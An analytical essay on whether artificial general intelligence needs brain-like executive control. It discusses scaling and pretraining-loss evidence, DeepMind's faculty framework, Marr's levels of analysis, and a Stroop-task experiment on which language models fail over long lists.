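Pretraining loss reflects neither of these. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, was responding to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a common limit on AI development. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is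 Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length, and they gained 15.5 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pretraining run, gained 10. Most of the progress in this period therefore came from outside pretraining.

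Progress seems to have sped up when each company adopted the new method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that began in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a similar index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If so, the scaling of 2024 and 2025 relied on a new idea about what to scale, though not an idea about the brain.

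Suketu Patel would object that written reasoning is scaffolding. Supporters of scaling have a reason to count it as part of the model's own ability, because the developers did not write the reasoning. They rewarded correct answers, and the models learned when to check a step or go back to the question. But a controller that exists only in the written reasoning still falls short of the one Patel wants.

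### Scale and method in the 2026 acceleration

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

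A rough calculation with Kaplan's 2020 scaling law shows how unusual this is. Starting from a loss of 0.90, the earlier rate would require about 1.6 times as much computation each year, and the later rate about 45 times as much. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on ordinary web text, so 45 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, a company already using all the computation it could get would not find 45 times more in a year. Either OpenAI improved its methods a great deal, or it had spare computation that it had not been using for pretraining.

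Both causes probably contributed to the acceleration. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes most of it to the results of long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's chart, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and used the computation it had in reserve. If so, the steep line on the chart reflects OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten when the backlog runs out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi likewise notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

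The measurement may also exaggerate the change. The loss is an average per token, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the improvement between those models would look too small and the graph would look too flat before 2026. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. The later slope is also based on less than a year of models. Microsoft has since tested its own model on the same code with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, so at least one other company can reach this range.

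Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that method matters a great deal. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4, finished in 2022, at about a fifth of that number. The newer models are much more capable, so computation alone can't explain most of the difference.

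Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of improvement. They took each year's public recipe for building a model and public collection of training text from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data let a model reach the same score with 12 times less computation, and better recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computation needed by roughly 44 times over six years.

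Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters, because much of it exists to make larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting the work into memory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this makes it hard to separate the contributions of scale and method. In his hypothetical example, a technique cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run a hundred thousand times larger. The technique would be of little use without the larger run, which would itself achieve much less without the technique.

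Further evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises an analysis of the contest, in which training became 31 times faster. One of the breakthroughs was a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A change to self-attention came much later, at record 58. The model was tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from the contest which ideas matter at the largest scale.

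If new methods account for a large share of progress, a simple form of the scaling view is wrong, because more chips alone would not have been enough. But the improvements that Patel and Han list are better optimisers, ways of encoding word order, ways of keeping numbers in a stable range, and better filtering of text. None of these is a cognitive mechanism, and engineers could choose among them by measuring which gave a better model for the same amount of computation. So evidence that methods matter gives Suketu Patel little support unless those methods control the model's goals.

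### What this predicts about executive control

Those who expect scaling to suffice can accept that AGI needs executive control as an ability. They predict that networks will learn it without anyone designing it in, because training rewards it. A model predicting the text of a document that begins with a request for an answer in French will do better if it keeps track of that request. In reinforcement learning on a programming task that takes hours, a model gets no reward if it loses track of the goal halfway through, however well it writes each line.

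If this prediction is right, larger and better-trained models should make fewer errors on conflict tasks, including tasks unlike any in their training. If the claim is about the network itself, they should improve when answering directly as well as when using code or written reasoning. Researchers might also find that some parts of a trained network have learned to gate what other parts pass on, which would mean that training had built the controller itself. But if several generations of models improved only on the conflict tasks they were trained on, Suketu Patel's account would look much more plausible.

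### Data, cost and narrow skills

A common objection is that developers will run out of text. The supply of human writing grows more slowly than the demand from training runs, and filtering the same collection repeatedly has diminishing returns. Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic data, text that models generate for training, can fill the gap. They add that large models depend less on careful selection than the small ones they trained, because large models have room to absorb lower-quality text. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage, since a model practising on checkable problems produces its own training material. This works most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. Skills such as handling a difficult meeting are harder to mark.

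Cost is a separate problem that developers ran into early. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, collected reports that large pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies. Large models were also expensive to use. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest model, $15 for its middle one and $4 for its smallest. A company that could transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one had little reason to sell the large one. OpenAI's 2026 record shows that pretraining had not ended, but developers had meanwhile focused on reinforcement learning, the cheaper way to improve their models.

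Reinforcement learning may not stay cheap to scale up. While it uses a small part of a company's computation, the company can multiply it by ten without buying much hardware. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, forecast for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Longer reasoning at run time has a similar difficulty, because users pay for it every time. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* is more optimistic, and a comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles more slowly than the length of the tasks they can complete. If so, each hour of human work that a model replaces is getting cheaper. High costs would delay AGI, but they would not show that it needs a different architecture.

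The objection about narrow skills applies most directly to executive control. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. This is roughly what Suketu Patel would expect, since the training helped most where developers had aimed it. But WeirdML scores kept rising at their old rate, so abilities outside the focus of training were still improving.

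The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that scaling gets credit for gains that come from elsewhere. He attributes much of the advance in programming to code interpreters, verification and the software around the model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest. Real projects have unclear goals and frequent interruptions, so weak executive control ought to show there. But they differ from benchmarks in other ways too, including missing information and the lack of any automatic check, so the gap alone can't show that weak control is the cause.

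Supporters of scaling can reply that pretraining is much less narrow than reinforcement learning. As the loss of OpenAI's models fell, they gained abilities the company had not chosen, and lower loss on code accompanied better conversation and mathematics. A model trained to predict human writing of all kinds has practised sticking to instructions in many settings, most of which no developer thought of as tests of control. Supporters have yet to show that this practice produces control that still works when the habit is strong and the task is new.

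## The view that the ability is needed but the brain's mechanism is not

Suketu Patel and the supporters of scaling disagree about how a machine could come to have executive control. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) leaves that question open and asks only whether a given machine has such control. The team describes what it thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to do and how to test for it, but deliberately does not say how the system should work inside.

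### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues propose eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight.

Their scheme divides attention into three parts, all of which a lifeguard at a crowded pool needs. Capacity is how many swimmers she can follow at once. Attentional control lets her watch the water for hours, even while a friend talks to her, and shift her gaze from the deep end to the shallow end when she decides to. Stimulus-driven attention turns her head when someone screams. The last two are in tension, because a lifeguard who focused too narrowly would miss the scream.

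The executive functions are a longer list of six. Two of them, inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility, correspond to the inhibition and shifting that Miyake and colleagues studied. The others are:

- Goal setting and maintenance means deciding what to achieve and keeping to it.
- Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.
- Conflict resolution means choosing an action when information, goals or possible responses compete.
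- Working memory means manipulating information in the head, as in mental arithmetic.

The Stroop task draws on at least three of the six. It also draws on attentional control, which many researchers count as an executive function, as Burnell and colleagues note.

None of the definitions mentions a mechanism, although one member of the team, Matthew Botvinick, was the lead author of a well-known 2001 paper on conflict monitoring, a process that some researchers assign to the anterior cingulate. The team thinks that some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. It even avoids dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because those terms refer to mechanisms of the human brain.

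Testing would have three stages. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that their answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and they should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten numbers.

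According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. Most people would be below the median on at least one. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would be. Nearly everyone struggles in some situations, so the claim may well be true, but it gives little idea of how poor a machine's executive control would have to be before it mattered.

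Burnell and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. Such a system would not count as AGI under a strict definition, but whether the weakness also causes trouble in practice is an empirical question. They see good theoretical reasons to expect that it does. For example, a system that could not plan would probably do badly on long tasks with many steps. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

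The grouping of abilities into faculties may also fit machines poorly, because it comes from research on people. In Fan's study of students, working memory and cognitive control were statistically almost the same thing. But de Langis et al. (2026) found that language models mostly beat normal human scores on classic tests of working memory, and that a larger working memory did not go with better scores on other executive tasks or on problem-solving benchmarks. When abilities don't rise and fall together, a single score for executive functions can mislead. If a model beats 80% of people on five of the six functions but only 5% on inhibitory control, its average percentile is about 68, well above the median, and the profile no longer shows the weakness that concerns Patel. Burnell and colleagues mention more sophisticated ways of combining tests, but publishing the separate scores would be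 simpler.

That will require tests that mostly did not exist when Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They invited outside researchers to design evaluations for the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing, which included attention and executive functions.

### Marr's levels

Burnell and colleagues cite David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, for the distinction between what a system does and how it does it. Marr (1982) explained it with the example of a supermarket cash register. A full understanding of the register covers three levels.

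The most abstract level is what the register computes and why. It adds because only addition satisfies the rules shoppers take for granted: buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is the notation and the procedure, or algorithm. Most registers add decimal digits from right to left and carry, but a binary procedure would produce the same totals. The lowest level is the physical device, which could be almost anything. Marr mentions a machine built from a children's wooden construction set that plays noughts and crosses and never loses.

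The Stroop task can be divided in the same way:

| Level | Cash register | Stroop task |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | The sum of the prices, because of the rules of fair billing | The ink colour, because the instruction asks for it |
| Representation and algorithm | Decimal digits with carrying, or binary | Suppress the word, or boost the colour, or measure the pixels |
| Physical device | Gears or transistors | Neurons or chips |

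Burnell and colleagues make demands only at the top level. Patel makes one at the middle level, since he wants a procedure in which the goal sets priorities from the outset and inhibits the habitual response. He does not ask for neurons and would presumably accept his controller on a chip, so arguing that silicon can do whatever neurons can does not answer him. His opponents need a different procedure that gives equally good results.

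Marr also suggested telling algorithms apart by how they fail, because different ones tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human perception showed him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. The Stroop experiment pushed the models in this way by giving them longer and longer lists. People take longer over conflicting items but remain accurate, whereas the models' accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that the models used a different procedure from people, but it does not show that only the human procedure can work.

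Marr did think that hardware mattered, though. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, written a few years before the book, Marr (1976) argued that the right algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would use one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use another. Brains and computers differ in their wiring. Connections are easy to add in a brain because they grow by themselves, and a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. The computers of Marr's day had only about as many connections as gates. A good way to control a brain could therefore be a poor way to control a computer.

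### Flight, mousetraps and minds

The underlying idea, which philosophers call multiple realisability, is that physically different things can have the same mental state or ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added that this is normal for things we define by their function, such as mousetraps, which have no design or material in common.

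The usual analogy in discussions of AI is that aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, so a machine should not need to copy the brain to think. Marr used birds to make the narrower point that studying feathers alone will never explain flight, because we need aerodynamics to understand why feathers and wings have the shapes they do.

The flight analogy is persuasive because aeroplanes exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes multiple realisability, the possibility of different mechanisms for the same thing, from multiple realisation, which requires actual cases. Flight has many actual cases, but human-level executive control has no agreed case outside brains, which is what Patel and his opponents are arguing about. A sceptic in 1850 who thought that only flapping wings could carry a person would have been wrong, but the variety of mousetrap designs could not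 have proved it.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, memory is probably multiply realisable and water is not, though recent critics doubt that multiple realisability is as common as philosophers used to assume. Two of those critics, Polger and Shapiro, treat the question in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* as a matter for scientific evidence rather than imagination. *Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity* (Bauer, 2013) reports Shapiro's suggestion that the evidence favours tight constraints on what a human-like mind can be made of. Recovery from brain injury offers some evidence for multiple realisability, since different neural structures can take over a lost function. But those structures are still brain tissue and may well follow the same procedure, so this mainly shows that a function can change location.

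Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap, but they stay up for the same reason birds do, which is that their wings push air downwards. How much of a mechanism is dispensable therefore depends on how finely one describes it. A fine description of the brain's mechanism would include the anterior cingulate, which presumably nobody thinks AGI needs. If "mechanism" instead means any process by which goals win over habits, then every system with the ability has the mechanism, and the claim that AGI needs it is trivially true. Patel makes a more interesting claim between these extremes, that the process must inhibit the habit instead of merely outweighing it.

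### What the success of transformers shows

The transformer is the closest equivalent to an aeroplane in this debate. About ten years ago, the most promising networks for speech and language were recurrent. Like the brain, they have feedback connections, and they take in one word at a time while carrying forward an internal state. The Transmitter lists several ways in which transformers differ. A transformer has the whole text available at once and labels each token with its position. Its only working memory is the text itself, which grows by one token at each step. It cannot wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a program that can. Self-attention also multiplies one set of activity by another, which would be awkward for neurons.

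From the same history, Murray draws the stronger conclusion in *The promise of NeuroAI* that recurrence, which engineers took from the brain, held language models back. Whether recurrence is a drawback may depend on the circumstances. According to The Transmitter, researchers are returning to designs with some recurrence partly because of the energy consumption of transformers, although these designs do not look much like neural circuits either.

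Transformers learned to translate, converse and program without the brain's mechanisms, which is some evidence that executive control won't need them either. But this evidence is limited, because it comes only from abilities that transformers can acquire. If some ability did need a different mechanism, we would expect it to be among the last few still missing, and Patel says executive control is one of those. The evidence gets stronger as the list of missing abilities gets shorter, but it can't rule out an exception.

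The Harvard cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman offers a reason for the pattern in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He argues that the problem an algorithm has to solve constrains it most strongly, because engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain brains. He reexamined two of the standard success stories for brain-inspired AI.

The first example is the family of vision networks that descends from Fukushima's. As Brooks pointed out, they apply the same detectors all over an image, but the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper differed widely. The regions they responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and some cells responded to one eye while others responded to both. Using the same detectors everywhere therefore contradicted the biology from the beginning, but it was the useful part because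 it greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn.

The other story is about reinforcement learning. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto published accounts of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 account uses temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the change between one prediction and the next. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they would have found the method in 1981. Between the two accounts, they worked out the structure of the learning problem.

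Gershman's view challenges Patel's programme, because he doubts that anyone can find principles by studying the brain without already having a theory of what to look for. The competing theories of the anterior cingulate illustrate this. But his argument does not show that the brain's mechanism is unnecessary. If a problem has few good solutions, evolution and engineers may independently reach the same one. Gershman observes that algorithms built for engineering often turn out to be good models of the brain, and he recommends treating such agreement as a sign that an algorithm is on the right track.

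Murray gives the example of a method that the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. NASA engineers developed it to help navigate spacecraft to the Moon and back. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that the same method best explained how people move their limbs towards a target in the dark. If executive control turns out to be like this, an AGI might well contain a mechanism similar to the brain's, and engineers might find it without studying the brain.

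### Does scaffolding count?

Testing what a system can do requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Patel counts only the trained model, answering directly. He excludes code and written reasoning, which he described to Dolan as "bolted onto" that model.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how a system's parts fit together, and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor predictor of how the product behaves. But they recognize that crediting a model with everything the software around it can do is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system searches the internet for the date of a battle, its answer is not evidence about its memory. They think testers will have to settle such issues for each test, and that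 people taking the same test should at least get the same tools as the machine.

The two sides differ even more over written reasoning. Burnell and colleagues count "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts that guide decisions, as one of a system's own abilities, while Patel considers written reasoning only scaffolding.

A person who uses a notebook is a useful test of both positions. An easily distracted building-site manager might write the day's main goal at the top of a page every morning and look at it after each phone call. Both sides would agree that if a psychologist is testing her memory for lists of words, writing them down spoils the test. But if her employer wants to know whether she finishes buildings on time, what she achieves with the notebook counts. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998, arguing that a notebook can be part of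 a person's memory if he always carries it and trusts what is written in it.

It is harder to say whether the manager has executive control. The page stores her goal, but she has to remember to look at it, notice that the last call has distracted her from it, and give up the more interesting thing she was about to do. Someone with no executive control would write down her goals and never read them. If an assistant followed the manager around, read the page aloud after every call and kept distractions away, the site might run just as well, but the assistant would be supplying much of the control.

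Writing code to pass the Stroop task falls somewhere between these cases. The model has to hold on to the instruction to name the ink colours and choose a method that suits it, which is goal maintenance in DeepMind's scheme. But a program that measures pixels has no habit of reading to inhibit. Patel is right that the result is no evidence about inhibitory control, but it is some evidence about goal maintenance. His other observation, that some models are inconsistent about whether they write code at all, is more damaging, because an external tool is of little help to a model that uses it only some of the time.

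Software that engineers write to remind a model of its goal at every step is more like the assistant. Under DeepMind's rule the whole system would still get the credit, which is reasonable if the software can help with every task, but software built for one kind of task cannot. A fair test would therefore use private tasks that nobody had designed special support for, and would let people and machines use the same general tools. A system that kept to its goals on this test would have the ability, whether the control came from its weights, its written reasoning or a program.

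Patel's worry is also more than a quibble about test conditions, because code can't remove every conflict so easily. It works on the Stroop task because a program can measure ink colour without reading the word, but in many real conflicts the distraction is harder to separate. If someone asks a model to summarise a letter that contains instructions, the model has to report those instructions without obeying them. Deleting the letter's text would leave nothing to summarise, so the model has to read the distracting words and still keep to its task.

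## The Stroop experiment on language models

A letter that contains instructions creates a realistic conflict, but one that is hard to score. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan wanted an established test of attention, so they gave language models the Stroop task, which psychologists have used since the 1930s.

### The task in people

John Ridley Stroop published the task in 1935. His participants took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting colour words, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name the colours of 100 plain squares, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Conflicting ink did not slow people down when they read the words. Researchers have replicated the effect for half a century, and it appears only in people who have learned to read the words.

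Conflict between word and ink mostly slows people down and adds only a few errors. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for comparing language models with people, reports human accuracy of 97.6% when word and ink agree and 92.5% when they conflict. People answered with the printed word on 4.2% of the conflicting items, which accounts for just over half of their errors on those items. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, Patel's team puts human accuracy at about 95%, even in sessions of up to an hour, or about two errors in a list of forty words.

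### How the team tested the models

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received a single image of a whole list, with an instruction either to read the words or to name their ink colours. The lists ranged from one word to forty, and there were five kinds:

- In congruent lists, every word matched its ink.
- In incongruent lists, every word conflicted with its ink.
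- Mixed lists shuffled matching and conflicting words together.
- Neutral lists used ordinary office words, which have no colour meaning.
- X lists replaced each word with a row of X's in coloured ink, with as many X's as the colour word had letters.

Each control tests a different explanation for failure. The X lists show whether a model can see forty colours and report them in order. The reading task shows whether it can read the words, and the neutral lists show whether any readable word interferes with naming colours. The congruent lists are the weakest control, because a model that ignores the instruction and reads every word gets full marks.

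The main results predate the June 2026 journal article by almost a year and a half. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) already described the failure on long lists in *Supplementary Materials*, posted on 22 January 2025. The journal article still called the two models state of the art in one place, and TechRadar reports that readers on Reddit complained about this.

### What the models got right and wrong

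When every word in the list conflicted with its ink color, both models did well on short lists and badly on long ones. The last column of this table multiplies the accuracy figures in TechRadar by list length.

| Model | Words in the list | Accuracy | Colours right, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 15% | 6.0 |
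| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 76% | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 24% | 9.6 |

The PNAS Nexus press release calls Claude stable through 20 words, although by that point it was getting about one word in four wrong.

GPT-4o got around five colours right however long the list was. A model that named the first five colours correctly and then read out the remaining words would score 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5% on lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 words, which is close to what GPT-4o scored. But its average at 40 words could also mean that it got about one list in seven entirely right and read out the words in the rest. Accuracy at each position in the list would show which happened. Claude's total varied with list length, from about 15 colours right in lists of 20 to only about 10 in lists of 40.

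A model could slip from naming colors into reading the words, because each answer it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. One mistaken answer that copies the printed word may therefore make another more likely. Patel could fairly reply that executive control exists to stop this.

Mixed lists were even harder. On the conflicting words in these lists, GPT-4o scored 1% at both 20 and 40 words, and Claude scored 10% at 40, according to *The Focus Failure* (2026), a blog post about the article. Dolan reports the same figures for incongruent lists, which conflicts with the press release's figures of 15% and 24% for the two models on incongruent lists of 40 words. The press release also reports near-zero accuracy on the conflicting words in mixed lists, so the blog post almost certainly has the labels right.

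Scores this low show that the models were not guessing. If there were five possible colours, random guesses would be right about 20% of the time, whereas a model that reads out the words gets every conflicting item wrong. Patel and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that performance on incongruent items fell toward chance levels, but on the mixed lists it fell well below chance, which is stronger evidence that the models had switched to reading the words instead of naming the colours.

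Mixed lists may be harder because matching words give the model no practice in overriding its reading of the word. If RED is printed in red, "red" is correct whether the model reads the word or names the colour. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern using images of two words. Of 13 openly available models, 12 gave the correct colour of a conflicting second word a higher probability when the first word had also conflicted. People also handle a conflict better straight after another one, which psychologists call conflict adaptation.

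Most of the control results support Patel's interpretation. Word reading stayed nearly perfect at every length, so the models could recognise the words and follow the list. Colour naming was completely correct only on the X lists, according to heise's *Stroop effect*. Accuracy on congruent lists was excellent but dropped somewhat at forty words. Conflict cannot explain that drop, since reading and naming give the same answer on a congruent list. Long lists of real words must therefore cause some errors for another reason, but far too few to explain the failure on incongruent lists.

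The team also reports a single conversation from 10 January 2025, in which it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten conflicting words and no instructions. Claude recognised the Stroop task and gave a colour for each word, but got only seven of the ten right. The team concludes that recognising the task is not enough to trigger conflict resolution. This is weak evidence, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

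### Newer models and runs with code

In September 2025 the team tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes the article as finding only "slight" improvements over the older models and continuing deficiencies in executive attention. The press release calls the results similar to the earlier ones. Neuroscience News wrote in its commentary that the newer models fell to near 0% on the mixed lists, but the press release gives that figure before discussing the newer models.

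The smaller sample matters more than it would in an experiment with separate trials. If one slip can lead a model to read out the rest of the list, forty answers from one image are closer to one observation than to forty. A handful of lists could then make a model look much better or worse than it is.

GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could also write and run code that did the task without errors. Some models used code in only some of their runs, so their average scores could be misleading. For example, a model that scored 100% on the half of its runs in which it wrote a program and 20% on the rest would average 60%, which is far from its score on either kind of run.

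All five models are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the long lists on any model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the current leading models still fail at forty words, or at what length they would. The team found only slight gains by September 2025, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. But the two sets of tests were only a few months apart and the second was small, so they are a poor basis for predicting what happened over the following year.

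### From the results to the architecture

Patel's team reaches its conclusion by elimination. The models understood the instruction, because they followed it on short lists. They could read the words, and they could name forty colours when the list contained only X's. They failed when readable words competed with the colours over a long list, so the team infers that the fault lies in resolving conflict. Transformers have no explicit component for this, and the team therefore considers the limitation "inherent to the architectural constraints" of transformer-based language models. It adds that recent design changes mostly improve memory, which does not help a model deal with conflict.

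The team's argument by elimination works well until its last steps. The results show that these models, given this kind of image and these instructions, could not keep naming colours while readable colour words competed for the answer. To conclude that the transformer is the cause, the team also has to rule out problems with the images and show that no transformer trained differently would do better.

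Naming colours from one long image tests vision and place-keeping as well as control. A model has to find each word, match it to its own ink rather than its neighbour's, and move on without skipping any. If a scorer compares answers position by position, one skipped word near the start can cause most of the later answers to be marked wrong. The models kept their place through forty items in both the X lists and the reading task, which largely answers this objection.

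The X lists are worse at ruling out a problem in how models encode images. An image encoder has to turn an image into vectors before a language model can work with it. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) studied this step in CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They made 100 images, each showing one of ten colour words in one of ten inks. For each image, CLIP picked the best match from ten captions that named different ink colours.

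CLIP picked the right ink colour for only about 20% of the images in which the word and ink colour conflicted, although it identified the word in 97.8% of them when the captions were about the word. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into meaningless strings, about 78% of its choices matched the ink. CLIP could therefore detect the colours, but a readable colour word usually overrode them. Adding different words to coloured images also pushed CLIP's vectors for those images much further apart than adding different colours to grey words did. Shifting a vector in a direction associated with a word reliably changed CLIP's choices, while shifting it in a direction associated with a colour had far less effect.

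If the encoders in GPT-4o and Claude have a similar imbalance, the ink colour reaches the rest of the network as a much weaker signal than the word. The X lists would not reveal this, because they contain no word to compete with the colour. In that case, training the encoder differently might work better than adding a controller. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how these models encode images, and CLIP failed with one word per image, whereas GPT-4o managed five. The imbalance alone also does not explain why longer lists are so much harder.

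*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) made the encoder's job harder by writing the question inside the image, next to the conflicting word. It found that multimodal models, which process images as well as text, still had not truly overcome the Stroop effect, despite rising scores on other colour tests. This supports Patel's doubt that better scores mean better control. However, it does not show which part of the model is responsible, because the question and the conflicting word pass through the same encoder.

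The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a small open model from 2024, on their single-word images. It named 60.0% of the conflicting colours correctly when they asked only for the ink colour, but 31.1% when they used a longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's focus to it. Across nine more wordings, with the same model and images, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. An accuracy of 15% on a Stroop list therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt might have changed the point at which GPT-4o failed.

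The tests given to people and models are only partly comparable. People take longer over conflicting words, which helps them stay accurate, but a transformer that answers directly does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the item is. Written reasoning would be the closest thing a model has to extra time, but Patel excludes it. Tests for people also often penalise slowness. *Do archery athletes’ hand dexterity, strength, and cognition exceed those of age-matched athletes and non-athletes?*, for example, counted how many conflicting colours each person named correctly in 45 seconds, whereas the experiment on the models counted only errors. The models' test was easier in length, since their longest list had 40 items and Stroop's participants completed 100. Differences in procedure could explain part of the gap of about 80 points between people and GPT-4o, but they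 are unlikely to explain all of it.

The biggest weakness in the argument about architecture is that the team never varied the architecture. It compared existing models, all of them transformers, without retraining or altering any, and those models differed in size, training data and much else. On incongruent lists of twenty words, GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude scored 76%. Being a transformer cannot explain this difference, so something else, perhaps the training, strongly affects how well a model handles long lists.

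Hu provides more direct evidence that a transformer can learn to deal with conflict. Two of the 13 models, both from the Qwen family, named every colour correctly in the two-word images. Hu then searched another model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for internal activity that changed with conflict. The search used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity into separate features. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when both words conflicted than when only the second one did.

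Hu set these features to zero and ran the model again. When the second word conflicted and the first did not, errors on the second word rose from 17.5% to 59.2%. When both words conflicted, those errors rose from 2.5% to 20.8%. Errors on matching words hardly changed. These features therefore helped the transformer override the printed word, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.
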